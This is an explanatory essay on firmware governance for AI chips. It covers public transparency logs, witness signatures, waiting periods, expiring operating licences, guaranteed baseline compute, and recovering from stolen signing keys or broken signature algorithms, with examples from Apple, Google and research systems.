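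In *CHAINIAC*, Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues (2017) extended this into a complete update system. They assumed that a state might coerce enough of a project's developers to produce a validly signed malicious release. A user's computer would still reject the release until the witnesses had checked it and added it to the public log. Nikitin and colleagues argue that this also protects the developers, because an attacker who depends on secrecy has less reason to coerce them.

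### Refusing an update or checking it later

A log's value depends heavily on whether the chip refuses unlogged updates or someone only checks for them afterwards. The transparency.dev project, which publishes log software, describes clients checking the inclusion proof before they accept an entry. Many systems check later, because a missing proof or an unavailable log could otherwise block an urgent repair.

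Ford gives two reasons why later checks can fail. Malicious firmware that is already running can switch off the function that would have reported it. Whoever controls the device or its internet connection can also stop the device from contacting the log.

A voluntary check by the chip's owner provides very little assurance, because an owner who wants to escape a governance rule won't report unlogged firmware.

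A chip could refuse every unlogged update but accept a logged one before its inspection is complete. Security repairs would then arrive quickly, since recording an update takes seconds while understanding it may take weeks, and inspectors would still know about every file they had to examine. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) proposed having monitors examine releases after publication so that their work would not delay users.

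The chip's read-only boot code should check the proof that an update was logged. If updatable firmware did this instead, and the boot code checked only the signature, an owner could write signed but unlogged firmware directly to the chip's storage and restart. The boot code would accept the signature, and the new firmware would have replaced the code that checks the proof.

That rules out a simple upgrade for chips already in use, since nobody can rewrite their boot code. A regulator could instead accept a chip's compute report, or renew its operating licence, only if attestation showed logged firmware. The chip could still run unlogged firmware, but the owner would have to explain the missing report or go without a licence.

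### What an offline chip can check

Some AI chips work in data centres with no internet connection, and an owner trying to avoid a rule could disconnect others. These chips can still check an inclusion proof, because everything they need arrives with the update or is already on the chip.

| Question | Can an offline chip answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did an authorized signer sign this file? | Yes, with the signer's public key |
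| Is the file in the log described by the checkpoint? | Yes, with the inclusion proof |
| Did enough witnesses sign the checkpoint? | Yes, with the witnesses' public keys |
| Is there a newer release? | No |
| Has a signer or witness lost its key since the checkpoint? | No |
| Has anybody found something harmful in the file? | No |

Without the witnesses' signatures, an offline chip couldn't tell whether it had received a false log made specially for it. An online chip could at least try to compare checkpoints with other machines.

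Witnesses can't tell an offline chip whether its firmware is current, either. An owner who dislikes a new restriction could keep the chip disconnected and continue to run the old release, which is properly signed and logged. To catch outdated software, CHAINIAC has witnesses sign a statement of the latest version at least once an hour. A computer that stops receiving these statements can detect a problem, but only if it has a reasonably accurate clock. Syta and colleagues suggest that a device could instead send a random number and check that the next signed statement includes it. If the chip is disconnected, somebody would have to carry the number out and bring the signed statement back.

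A chip may also have been offline for so long that the witnesses have changed their keys. In CHAINIAC, each group of witnesses signs the keys of a later group, so a chip that knows only the old keys can follow these signatures to the current ones. Some signatures skip ahead many groups, so the chip needs only a small number of checks even after years of changes.

### The Apple and Google logs in 2026

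Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. The servers can only process a user's data in readable form, so Apple needed a way to show which software would receive it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a public log with measurements of all the code that runs on the servers. Before sending a request, the user's device checks each server's attestation against the log, then encrypts the request so that only servers running logged software can read it.

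According to Apple, if the user's device finds inconsistencies in the log, it doesn't send the request and the user sees an alert. The server's secure boot requires only Apple's signature. A server might therefore start a signed but unlogged image, but properly working phones would send it no requests. A regulator that rejected reports from chips with unlogged firmware would use much the same method.

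In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) took apart the software on a Mac and an iPhone and found the program that checks the servers' attestations. They also found that the servers did not always behave as Apple's published source code suggested. For example, the servers accepted access tokens with invalid signatures, although the code included a check for them. This flaw did not open the service to outsiders, who still needed another valid token, but it shows that reading published source code is not enough to establish what a server does.

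In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where it runs on NVIDIA AI chips, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to let outsiders verify every layer, from firmware to applications, and to publish all the binaries (compiled programs). Apple also keeps an append-only record of the hardware. For parts that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

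Apple has extended its transparency commitments to firmware on another company's hardware, which is a useful precedent for AI chips. But Apple alone still approves the software its devices will trust. It also signs the phone software that checks the log, and a phone with secretly altered software could skip the check.

Google announced its earlier log for Pixel phones in *Pixel Binary Transparency* (2023). The log covers official factory images for the Pixel 6 and later models. Each entry contains a name identifying the build and a hash representing the operating system images. *Pixel Binary Transparency* explains that Google publishes the entry separately from signing the image, so an attacker with only the signing key can't add one.

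The owner has to check the phone by connecting it to a computer and running a program that reads the phone's build name and hash, looks for them in the log, and prints "OK" or "FAILURE". Google's instructions don't describe the phone refusing to start an unlogged image. The basic check also gets the hash from software running on the phone, so malicious firmware could report the hash of a genuine release. Google also offers a more thorough check.

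In 2026 Google extended its logs to many of its own Android applications and to system modules it can update separately. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* covers production versions released after 1 May. It describes a log entry as "a certificate of intent", because a signature alone can't show that Google meant to release a file. Google writes that any attempt to deploy a one-off version will be "detectable", a weaker promise than saying devices will refuse it.

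| System | What the log covers | Who checks | What happens to signed software missing from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAINIAC (research prototype) | Software releases | The user's computer, before installation | The computer refuses it |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Server software | The user's device, before sending a request | The server gets no user data |
| Google's Pixel log | Factory images for the Pixel 6 and later | The owner, by hand | The phone can run it, but the owner can detect it |
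| Google's application and module logs | Production versions released after 1 May 2026 | Anyone who uses Google's tools | The device can run it, but a check can detect it |

For a governance rule, CHAINIAC's approach is the strongest of the four, and Apple's is the most practical for chips already in use. The Pixel approach protects owners who want to know what they are running, but it would do little to stop an owner who wanted to evade a rule.

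### A stolen key

A thief with a chipmaker's signing key could sign firmware that has no compute limit. If chips require proof that an update is in the public log, the thief also has to get the file into the log.

The log could accept entries only from people who prove their identity with a separate key, kept in a different place. A thief who stole the signing key would then need that key too. If the log accepted anything with a valid firmware signature, the thief could add a false update, and chips would run it. The entry would still be public, and the chipmaker could see that it had never released that version. ASUS could have discovered the false updates in the ShadowHammer attack months earlier if it had kept such a log and compared the entries with its releases.

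That comparison has to happen automatically and quickly. A log that nobody watches gives the thief as much time as having no log. Even a prompt warning may come after the laboratory has installed the file. Regulators would then know which firmware to look for, but they would need attestation or inspections to find the chips running it.

### A secret order for a targeted update

If chips require witnessed log entries, a chipmaker can't carry out a government's order for a special firmware image in complete secrecy. The company might have to stay silent, but witnesses in other countries could publicly ask why the image exists.

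The government could also try to command the witnesses. As with signers, no single state should be able to command enough of them to approve an entry. If a rule binds rival states, each should have its own witness that receives every entry, even if the chip doesn't require every witness to sign.

A log entry alone may reveal little, since a hash shows that a file exists but not what it does. Witnesses should also receive the file, or the signer should have to publish it by a deadline. Chipmakers also have innocent reasons to make unusual images, such as testing a repair with one customer. If dozens of these appeared each month without explanation, a targeted image would be easy to miss. The signer could reduce this risk by recording the purpose of each special release and roughly how many devices should receive it.

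If the log covers only firmware, a government could change the rules for one laboratory without a special firmware image. A new parameter file might raise the laboratory's compute limit, or a new licence might exempt it. The log therefore has to include every signed file that can change a rule, and the chip has to require proof that each file is in the log.

### A malicious change that everyone receives

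A log helps least when somebody hides a malicious change in a normal release. For example, witnesses would have had no reason to object to SolarWinds' compromised release. Researchers could examine the logged file later only if the signer also published it.

Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, showed that a log entry proves little about what a program does. They built a small imitation of Apple's system, with two servers that processed photographs. One server did only the expected work, while the other also kept about 48 kilobytes of data from which they could reconstruct a small version of the photograph almost perfectly. Both programs were in the log, passed the same attestation checks and returned identical pictures for all 27 test photographs.

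The experiment did not use Apple's servers, and Husain and Nguyen don't claim that Apple keeps users' photographs. They authorized both programs themselves, so the experiment tested what happens when an approved program misbehaves. Logged firmware would pass the same checks even if it ignored a compute limit only on chips with certain serial numbers.

Somebody therefore has to read and understand the firmware. Governments and large customers could pay specialists to examine each release, and the chipmaker could offer rewards for finding hidden functions, as Apple does for its cloud software. Access to source code makes this easier. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) lists AMD, Intel and Arm among the companies that have published the source code of some security-critical firmware. Inspectors should record which version they examined and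 what they found, because a log entry alone shows only that inspection was possible.

Inspectors who read source code also need to know that the logged file was built from it. Reproducible builds let them check this. In CHAINIAC, "build verifiers" compile each release separately and sign only if their result matches the developers' file. In tests with more than a hundred verifiers, the process took an average of five minutes per Debian package, most of it spent compiling. Apple's Private Cloud Compute doesn't offer this assurance, since Dittmar and colleagues report that outsiders can't reproduce its builds.

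### Patches and rules that must stay confidential

Publishing every update immediately could help attackers. A skilled attacker can often find the flaw a security patch repairs by comparing the patch with the previous firmware, then exploit chips that don't have the patch yet. A chipmaker may reasonably want to repair most machines before it publishes the details.

The chipmaker can log the patch's hash immediately and publish the file later. The public then knows that an update exists and when the chipmaker recorded it. When the file is published, anyone can check that it matches the logged hash, so the chipmaker can't replace an embarrassing file with a harmless one. Apple uses this kind of delay for Private Cloud Compute, promising to publish software within 90 days of logging it or once the relevant updates are available, whichever is sooner.

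The delay also gives a malicious update time to work. A substantial training run can finish within ninety days, so firmware that secretly lifted a compute limit might have allowed one before outsiders could read the code. Inspectors from the states bound by the rule could examine the file during the delay. Nikitin and colleagues similarly suggest that companies that don't want to publish source code could show it only to build verifiers who had signed non-disclosure agreements. But the inspectors would also learn early about the flaw being patched, and an intelligence agency might exploit it. A delay of days or a few weeks, with a fixed end, would limit both risks.

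Witnesses could enforce the deadline by refusing to sign new checkpoints while a file was overdue. That would pressure the chipmaker, but it would also block the next security patch. A milder penalty would be to sign only updates marked urgent until the missing file appeared, although the chipmaker could abuse that label.

Confidential rules are harder to justify than confidential patches. A regulator might want to hide the pattern of activity that triggers an inspection, because owners who knew it could stay just below the threshold. The regulator could publish the code, keep only the threshold confidential, and record a hash of the file containing the threshold in the log. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing it would prevent outsiders from finding the threshold by hashing every plausible number until one matched.

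Owners could then see what the chip measures and what it can do to them, but not the threshold that makes it act. Keeping the threshold secret may be acceptable if crossing it leads to an inspection. It is much less acceptable if crossing it stops the chip, because an owner can't comply with a limit it doesn't know or show that the regulator applied it unfairly. Keeping the code secret would be even worse, because the owner couldn't tell a confidential rule from the hidden control that the log is meant to expose.

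## Limiting what a valid signature can do

A chip will normally run an update once every required party has approved it and witnesses have confirmed that it is in the public log, even if the approvers made a mistake or colluded to abuse their power. A designer can reduce the harm by making the chip wait before running an update, or reject certain changes no matter who signs them.

Each of these limits has to be enforced by something the update can't change. Designers of software built on Ethereum, a public blockchain, often neglect this. Many projects process transactions on separate, cheaper networks, and some give users an "escape hatch" to withdraw their money if the operator stops cooperating. IPTF, which publishes design guidance on Ethereum's website, warns that an escape hatch guarantees nothing if the operator can remove it with an upgrade. It cites *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups*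 (2025), which found that 86% of 129 such projects allowed instant upgrades without giving users time to leave.

### Keeping a number within a range

In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, a smaller majority can change parameters, but only within a set range. Suppose a chip's compute limit is 10^26 operations and the range runs from 10^25 to 10^27. The chip would reject a limit of 10^30 even if everyone who approves parameters had signed it. The signers could still cut the limit tenfold, so an owner should care about the bottom of the range as much as a regulator cares about the top.

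A narrow range soon goes out of date. If the compute used in frontier training keeps doubling every six months, it will grow tenfold in about 20 months. A limit that kept pace would by then have reached the top of the range, and the larger majority would have to agree on a new range.

The signers could also move the limit from one end of the range to the other overnight. A cap on each change, such as a factor of two every six months, would prevent this but slow the response to a sudden danger. Under that cap, lowering the limit from 10^26 to 10^25 would take four steps spread over 18 months.

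A range limits only the people who sign parameters. Someone who signs firmware could make the counter record only one operation in ten, which would raise the effective limit tenfold without changing its set value.

### Waiting before an update takes effect

A waiting period, which blockchain developers call a timelock, delays an approved update for a fixed time before it takes effect. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) reviews the use of timelocks in organizations that manage shared software and funds through votes recorded on a blockchain. During the wait, outsiders can check that the code matches what the voters approved and look for hidden harm. But the update still takes effect unless somebody has the power to stop it.

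Open-source software offers some evidence that short waits help. The blog post *package managers need to cool down* (2026) describes tools that refuse to install a new version of a program until it has been public for several days. Eight of the ten attacks William Woodruff examined had a window of opportunity of less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have blocked most of them. It would not have blocked the altered ASUS updater, which went unnoticed for months.

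Cancelling an update is harder on an AI chip than on a blockchain. An owner could load an update that removes a compute limit, then keep the chip offline during the waiting period so that no cancellation message reaches it. The chip should therefore activate an update only after receiving a signed statement, issued at the end of the wait, that nobody has cancelled it. The issuer should use a different key from the approvers, because otherwise someone who stole the approvers' keys could also sign the statement. The issuer could block any update, including repairs, by withholding the statement.

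The chip also needs a reliable starting time for the waiting period. Dependabot, a tool that automatically updates software components, measures the age of some components from the date a developer recorded the code, so a version recorded 100 days ago but released yesterday passes a seven-day wait immediately. A firmware signer could exploit the same weakness by preparing an update months in advance. The wait should therefore start when the log's witnesses first confirm the update's entry.

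The main drawback of a waiting period is that it also delays repairs. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates the average time to exploit a flaw at −7 days, so attacks begin, on average, a week before a patch exists. The average was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. These figures don't measure attacks on AI chips specifically. If chips followed the same pattern, a 30-day wait would leave owners exposed for about 37 days.

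Dependabot lets security updates skip its waiting period, but a chip can't verify that an update labelled as a repair is one. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*, which rates Ethereum's cheaper networks, allows two exceptions to its waiting periods that are harder to abuse. For the middle rating, a network must give users at least seven days to leave before an upgrade, unless a security council initiates it. The council needs at least eight members, and three quarters of them must agree. For the top rating, the network must give users at least 30 days, and it can upgrade instantly only to fix a bug that the system itself has detected, for example by receiving two valid proofs that contradict each other.

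A chip could rarely detect flaws in its own firmware, since researchers usually have to find them. The council's exception would be easier to copy. An update with three of five signatures might take effect after 30 days, while one with all five could take effect immediately. One uncooperative signer could delay an urgent repair by a month but couldn't block it.

Advance notice is less useful to a chip owner than to a blockchain user, who can withdraw money before an unwelcome change. The chip owner can object, go to court or move important work elsewhere, but cannot take the chip out of the scheme. Notice of a stricter limit also gives a laboratory time to rush through a training run that the limit would forbid.

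### Separate keys for repairs and rules

The firmware needs two signing keys if the vendor is to repair most of it alone without having power over the rule that restricts computation. The repair key might cover the firmware for memory, cooling and networking, while the rule key covers the code that measures and restricts computation. Hardware would keep the two apart.

This arrangement can delay repairs when a flaw affects both parts. For example, a networking fault might let an attacker send false measurements to the rule's code, and the repair might change the format of those measurements. The vendor could finish its part of the repair in a day, but the chip couldn't use it until the rule's approvers had signed a matching change. During a dispute, owners might have to choose between running the flawed version and switching the chip off.

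### Letting owners decline

The most familiar limit on a signer is that owners can decline to install an update. This protects them from hostile firmware, but it also lets them keep an old rule by not installing the update that changes it. Rollback protection doesn't prevent this, because it stops a chip from returning to an older version but can't make it move to a newer one.

Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary updates sufficient for a chip that only attests, because its reports show which set of guarantees currently applies. Other parties can then decide whether to accept reports from an outdated version.

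A similar approach might work for rules if states threatened to retaliate against anyone who failed to attest to the latest version. Aarne and Petrie see several ways a state could cheat. It could delay installing a new restriction until its rivals had done so, leaving only its own chips able to break the restriction. It could also move some chips to a secret data centre and claim that they could not attest because they were lost in transit.

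Voluntary updates work better if the first rules are very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine that, after a serious AI incident, new chips block all workloads above a moderate size unless someone has approved that type of workload. Later updates add exceptions, so owners have a reason to install them. But better algorithms could eventually make smaller workloads dangerous too, and owners could decline an update that lowered the size limit.

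Owners could also consent in advance. Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, in which an owner locks its chips to a set of rules for a fixed time. Two rival laboratories might commit for a year and promise to renew three months before the end, so a missed renewal would serve as a warning. If neither wanted to go first, they could take turns committing a few chips at a time. This gives no outside authority power over either laboratory, but it works only for rules both accept.

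### Two ways to force an update

A rule can bind owners who dislike it only if the chip stops working, or works less well, when its firmware gets too old. Sending the chip a command to stop would be unreliable because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the command. FlexHEG's two mechanisms therefore both rely on permission that expires.

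One limit is an operating licence that sets a minimum firmware version. Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processor would block the AI chip if the chip had run too long without a new licence, or if the licence required a later version than the one installed. If the approvers want everyone to move from version 11 to version 12, the next licence sets version 12 as the minimum, and owners have to update to keep their chips running. Licences can arrive by any route, so a data centre doesn't need an internet connection to receive them. An operator worried about leaks could use a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction.

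The other mechanism is an update that expires. In Aarne and Petrie's example, each firmware version lasts three months, after which the chip locks down or falls back to stricter rules. Early versions might last only a month, so that bug fixes would reach owners quickly. All the approvers must sign a new version, but a majority can extend the life of the current one.

A licence can name a single chip, which lets the issuer refuse one customer. Extending a firmware version's expiry date would normally apply to everyone running that version. Expiring updates therefore give signers less power than licences do to single out an owner, although they can still stop everyone at once.

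Both mechanisms need a way to measure time. Petrie and Aarne suggest either a secure clock or a counter of processor cycles. With a cycle counter, an owner could leave chips idle and use the saved allowance after a rule change. Owners might also stockpile licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators could require proof that a chip had used its old licences before issuing more.

### What a 90-day period allows

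Suppose every licence lasts 90 days and the approvers tighten a compute limit on 1 June. An owner who renewed on 31 May can run under the old limit for 89 more days, until 29 August. If renewal dates are spread evenly over the 90 days, the average chip has about 45 days left under the old limit.

A laboratory could complete a large training run in 89 days. In that time, 100,000 chips averaging 4 × 10^14 operations a second each would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, which is 30 times the EU's threshold of 10^25.

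Suppose the approvers can't agree on whether to renew the licences, and nobody can extend them. One ninetieth of the chips stop each day, so a third have stopped after 30 days and all of them within 90. With expiring firmware, every chip running a given version could stop on the same date. If that version expired ten days after negotiations failed, the approvers would have only ten days to settle the dispute.

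Halving the period has these effects:

| | 90-day licences | 45-day licences |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time under the old rule | 89 days | 44 days |
| Average time under the old rule | About 45 days | About 22 days |
| Time until every chip stops in a deadlock | Up to 90 days | Up to 45 days |
| Renewals per chip over five years | About 20 | About 41 |
| Daily renewals for a million chips | About 11,000 | About 22,000 |

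The shorter period halves how long owners can ignore a new rule, but also how long the approvers have to resolve a deadlock. It does not prevent the training run in the example, which would still reach about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 44 days. To keep the run below 10^25 operations, licences would have to last less than three days, and a three-day dispute or communications failure could then stop every chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends that licences last long enough, for example several days, for someone to restore a broken connection or carry in new licences on a storage device.

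Some chips may not be able to support short licences. Petrie suggests recording used licences in spare fuses, but estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. With 20 spare fuses and a working life of five years, a chip could use one licence about every 91 days. For 45-day licences, it would need about 40 fuses.

A waiting period can lengthen the delay. If the approvers decide on 1 June that a rule will apply from 1 July, an owner could renew on 30 June and keep the old rule until 28 September, 119 days after the decision. The issuer can avoid this by making every old-rule licence issued after the decision expire on 1 July. The last old-rule licence to expire would then be one issued on 31 May, so the waiting period would add nothing to the original 89-day delay.

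### Who could stop the chips

If chips must be updated to keep running, any government that can withhold the next signature can use that power to demand concessions. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which one state has found a way around the restrictions on its own chips. By refusing to sign, it could shut down its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

If a majority of approvers can extend the current firmware version, one state can't block an extension alone. In a group of five, three would have to refuse, but in a group of three, two could block an extension to extract concessions from the third. Letting any single approver extend the firmware would prevent that, but each approver could then keep the old rules in force for its own chips.

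Operating licences involve the same choice. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so that all of them would have to refuse before a chip stopped. This protects owners well, but one state could keep issuing licences that let its own laboratory run outdated firmware. If five states all had to sign each licence, none could exempt its own laboratory, but any one of them could stop a chip. Requiring three of the five signatures reduces both dangers, since three states would have to act together either to exempt a chip or to stop it.

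O'Gara and colleagues describe a version in which a chip with an expired licence might run at reduced capacity instead of shutting down. Refusing a licence during a dispute would then do less damage, but a laboratory with enough slow chips might still be able to do the forbidden work.

### A guaranteed minimum of computation

A baseline ruleset would guarantee owners some use of their chips, and no later rule could remove that guarantee. A chip whose licence or firmware had expired would fall back to this baseline. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights.

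Petrie and colleagues propose two kinds of guarantee. A chip could run any workload if it belonged to a small cluster with too little outside bandwidth to join a larger one. Even in a large cluster, it could run specific workloads that authorities had signed as safe, such as a particular model with its safeguards in place. Nobody could withdraw that approval later.

The approvers could then no longer ban small models everywhere or shut down a bank's approved model by withholding a signature. Aarne and Petrie think that a generous baseline might make lifetime extensions unnecessary. States might also accept majority voting more readily if they could fall back to the baseline when they disliked a new rule. But major states would probably refuse to risk losing access to frontier research indefinitely.

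Choosing the size of the guarantee is difficult. If it covers clusters of 64 chips, each averaging 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a cluster would need more than 12 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. A cluster of 1,024 chips would get there in about nine months, so guaranteeing that size would leave little for the threshold to restrict. The safe size could also shrink as algorithms improve, but the approvers couldn't lower a permanent guarantee.

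Irrevocable approval of a workload carries a similar risk, because people may discover a model's dangers long after its release. If states could approve their own workloads, they could also undermine an international rule.

Petrie and Aarne themselves identify a major drawback: nobody could patch a security flaw in the baseline without the users' cooperation. If a flaw let a large cluster appear to be many small ones, an owner could let its licence expire, fall back to the baseline and train a forbidden model. Withholding the next licence would have no effect, because the chip would no longer need one.

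Many owners would install the patch voluntarily, but the ones trying to escape the rule would not. The approvers could require the patch before they renewed anyone's full licence. That would pressure owners who needed full performance, but the approvers could use the same pressure to make them give up the baseline. If the chip blocked every change to the baseline, it would protect the owner from that pressure but also make the flaw permanent.

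A simple baseline would be less likely to contain such a flaw. For example, a fixed cap on the speed of a chip's outside connections should be easier to check than a program that recognizes approved models. Aarne and Petrie expect even a basic version to be very hard to build into early flexHEG devices, though designers might add one later.

They also consider provisions forbidding certain kinds of future rules, such as any rule that favours one state. Enforcing these would be difficult because the chip would need a precise technical test for favouritism. A rule that slowed down one type of chip might look neutral in the code, even if only one country used that type.

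### Chips that only attest

A chip that only attests needs no licence to run, so its signer has much less power to coerce the owner. But the other parties have to accept that the chip will only report forbidden work, not block it.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to compare the two kinds of agreement. They give a value of 1 to keeping the agreement and call the value of winning an AI race V. The chance that the race ends in catastrophe is c, and p is the chance that a state wins if it breaks the agreement first. Losing and catastrophe both count as zero. Breaking the agreement is worthwhile if:

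V × (1 − c) × p > 1

With V = 1.5 and c = 10%, a state would need more than a 74% chance of winning. If chips only attest, the state's rivals can drop their own restrictions as soon as they detect the violation, which keeps its chance of winning closer to 50%. If chips enforce the rules, a state that secretly found a way around them could build a larger lead, because its rivals' chips would remain restricted until enough parties signed an update lifting the restrictions.

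The result depends heavily on these assumed numbers. The model treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge is probably unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.3, the state would need only about a 68% chance of winning. An agreement based on attestation could also collapse very suddenly, since every party would already own unrestricted chips. Enforcement would be safer if a few hours of forbidden work could give one side a decisive advantage, but Aarne and Petrie do not currently find that especially plausible.

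*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests a middle option between attestation and enforcement. Chips would need licences, but each country would license its own chips, using a small set of designated chips. An outside verifier would monitor all communication with the designated chips, so it would see every licence request, including any from a secret data centre, but couldn't refuse one. The country would still be vulnerable to sabotage of the designated chips, so it would need to keep spares in highly secure places.

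## Replacing keys after a theft or a broken algorithm

A company whose signing key is stolen has to make every chip reject that key and accept a new one. Whether it can do this depends on where the chip stores the public key and who may change it, both of which the designers decided before manufacture. A mathematical advance that breaks a signature algorithm does wider damage than a theft because it compromises every key of that type at once.

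### Recovering from a theft

The signer should take these steps in order:

1. Find out which files the key has signed.
2. Stop routine signing.
3. Install a new key.
4. Revoke the old key, so that chips reject anything signed with it.
5. Raise the minimum firmware version.
6. Collect attestations from the whole fleet.

The signer can find out what the key has signed by comparing the hardware security module's records with its own list of releases and the public log. If intruders only sent requests to the module, this should identify every file they signed. If they copied the key, as happened at MSI, no list can be complete, because they can sign more files on their own computers.

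The signer should stop using the key but not destroy it yet. Many chips accept a new key only in an update signed with the old one, so destroying the old key too early could leave the signer unable to update them.

A chip has to install the new key before revoking the old one, because a chip that revoked its only key could never accept another update. A cautious design would install the new key, restart the chip with firmware signed by it, and burn the fuse that revokes the old key only after the restart succeeds.

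Raising the minimum firmware version that a chip accepts can block malicious files that revocation might miss. If intruders misused the signing module without copying the key, the signer might keep the key and block only the malicious release. Raising the minimum does little against a thief who has a copy of the key, because the thief can put any version number on a new image.

A thief can also use rollback protection against the signer. Suppose a chip has 32 version fuses and lets a single update burn all of them. The thief signs an image with version 32, and every chip that runs it then rejects the company's genuine version 12. The company can relabel its next release as version 32, but it can't raise the number again to block releases with flaws found later. A limit on how far one update can raise the minimum version would prevent this.

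Attestation shows which chips have changed keys, as long as it covers the revocation fuses, the minimum version and the current firmware. It may not reveal that a chip ran malicious firmware last month and has since returned to a genuine release. A regulator should therefore distrust any running total of computation that the chip stored during that period.

Operating licences could push owners to install the new key, but firmware signed with the stolen key can skip the licence check. The chips whose owners most want to keep the old key are therefore the hardest to update.

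### Where the chip stores the public key

If the public key is in read-only boot code, nobody can replace it. A later stage of firmware could reject the old key, but if someone wrote an image signed with that key directly to the chip's storage, the boot code would still accept it, so the only complete repair is to replace the chip.

Fuses allow a limited number of key replacements. Caliptra's fuses hold a hash of a list of the manufacturer's public keys. The list can hold up to four elliptic-curve keys and 32 keys for LMS, a quantum-resistant algorithm. Other fuses mark individual keys as revoked. If a thief steals the first elliptic-curve key, the manufacturer can revoke it and sign with the second. This works only if the manufacturer stored the private keys separately, because otherwise a thief could steal all four at once and leave no replacement.

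Some chips have blank fuses for keys chosen later, so the signer can create a replacement after the theft, when it knows what went wrong. But if the stolen key can authorize adding keys, the thief may fill the blank fuses first.

A key in rewritable storage is the easiest to replace. Computer makers could therefore use a firmware update to replace the test keys exposed in PKfail, while the fused Boot Guard keys leaked from MSI stayed in use on existing machines. Rewritable storage needs its own protection, because anyone who can write to it can install a key.

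A device can't be repaired if its first check will always accept the stolen key, or if its boot code supports no sound signature algorithm. The regulator must then decide whether to keep accepting the device's reports. If it keeps accepting them, it relies on physical security and the owner's honesty.

### Separating root keys from everyday keys

The Update Framework (TUF) is a published design for software update systems that can survive the theft of some of their keys. It grew out of *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (2010), by Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues. TUF divides the work among four kinds of key:

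- Root keys sign a list of every other key and the number of signatures needed for each task.
- Targets keys sign the hashes of the software files.
- A snapshot key signs a list of the current versions of those records.
- A timestamp key signs a short-lived statement that the snapshot is the latest.

The root keys stay offline, and their holders need them only when the list of keys changes. The timestamp key must always be available, so it can be kept on an online server. A thief with only the timestamp key could make outdated software look current, but couldn't get new code accepted.

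If someone steals a targets key, the root holders sign a new list without it. They can replace root keys the same way. If the current list is version 7, version 8 needs enough signatures from the root keys named in version 7 and enough from those named in version 8. The first set of signatures shows that the old holders approved the change, and the second shows that the new holders have working keys. A device that has been offline since version 5 checks versions 6, 7 and 8 in turn.

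An AI chip using this scheme would have a hash of the root keys fused in, and the root keys would authorize the keys that sign monthly firmware. The chip would also have to record the version number of the latest key list in fuses. Otherwise an owner could reinstall an old list in which the stolen key was still valid.

TUF doesn't help if a thief steals enough root keys to approve a new list of trusted keys. The thief can then do everything the root holders can, so the signer has to replace the root keys another way. On a chip, that means using a spare fuse slot or new hardware.

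### Who may authorize an emergency replacement

Anyone who can authorize a replacement key can authorize one of their own and sign firmware with it, so the power to replace keys is also the power to sign. Suppose three of five governments must approve each release, but the vendor alone holds an emergency key that can replace the governments' keys if they are lost. A thief or a court would then need only the emergency key to get firmware signed without any government's approval.

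Backups raise the same problem. A company might leave a copy of its root key with a bank or a law firm in case its own building burns down, which is key escrow in the ordinary sense. It can avoid handing over a complete key by splitting the key into shares and giving them to several custodians in different countries.

In an emergency, speed matters mainly for revoking the stolen key, so a designer could create an emergency key that can only revoke other keys. Someone who stole it could interrupt updates but could not install code, and the chip could block any attempt to revoke its last working key. Adding a key could require an entry in the public log, a waiting period of several days and as many signatures as changing a governance rule. During the wait, the chips would keep running their current firmware but would get no fixes. Someone would need the power to extend any licences that might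 expire in that time.

### When the mathematics fails

Dividing a key among several parties protects it from theft, but not from a forger who can calculate the private key from the public one. With RSA, the forger would do this by factoring the public number n. A three-of-five threshold scheme wouldn't prevent the forgery, because the forger wouldn't need any of the shares. Requiring five separate RSA signatures would fail too, because the forger could repeat the calculation for each public key.

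If RSA were broken, the hardware module would have no record of the forged signatures, and the recovery procedure would fail at several points. Replacing one RSA key with another would not help. If log witnesses, licence issuers and the chips' own attestation keys also used RSA, a forger could fake their signatures too.

An update that moves a chip from a broken algorithm to a sound one must itself carry a signature the chip already accepts, and a forger could produce that signature too. The signer therefore has to make the change before forgery becomes practical, or rely on a second algorithm that still works.

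### The findings of late 2026

On 2 December, the NSA (2026) advised owners, operators and vendors of US national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It cited recent discoveries by AI companies and the existing threat from quantum computers. It also warned that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so buying the wrong equipment now could mean replacing it later.

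Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI followed with a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. They restricted access to the findings and brought the migration of their own systems forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

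The statement names no algorithm, so it gives no basis for concluding that any chip's firmware signing is broken. US agencies similarly described the recent advances as no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). But the secrecy prevents chip buyers from checking whether a particular product is affected. If a firmware signature algorithm had such a weakness, whoever found it first could sign firmware for every chip that relied on the algorithm, without stealing a key or obtaining a court order.

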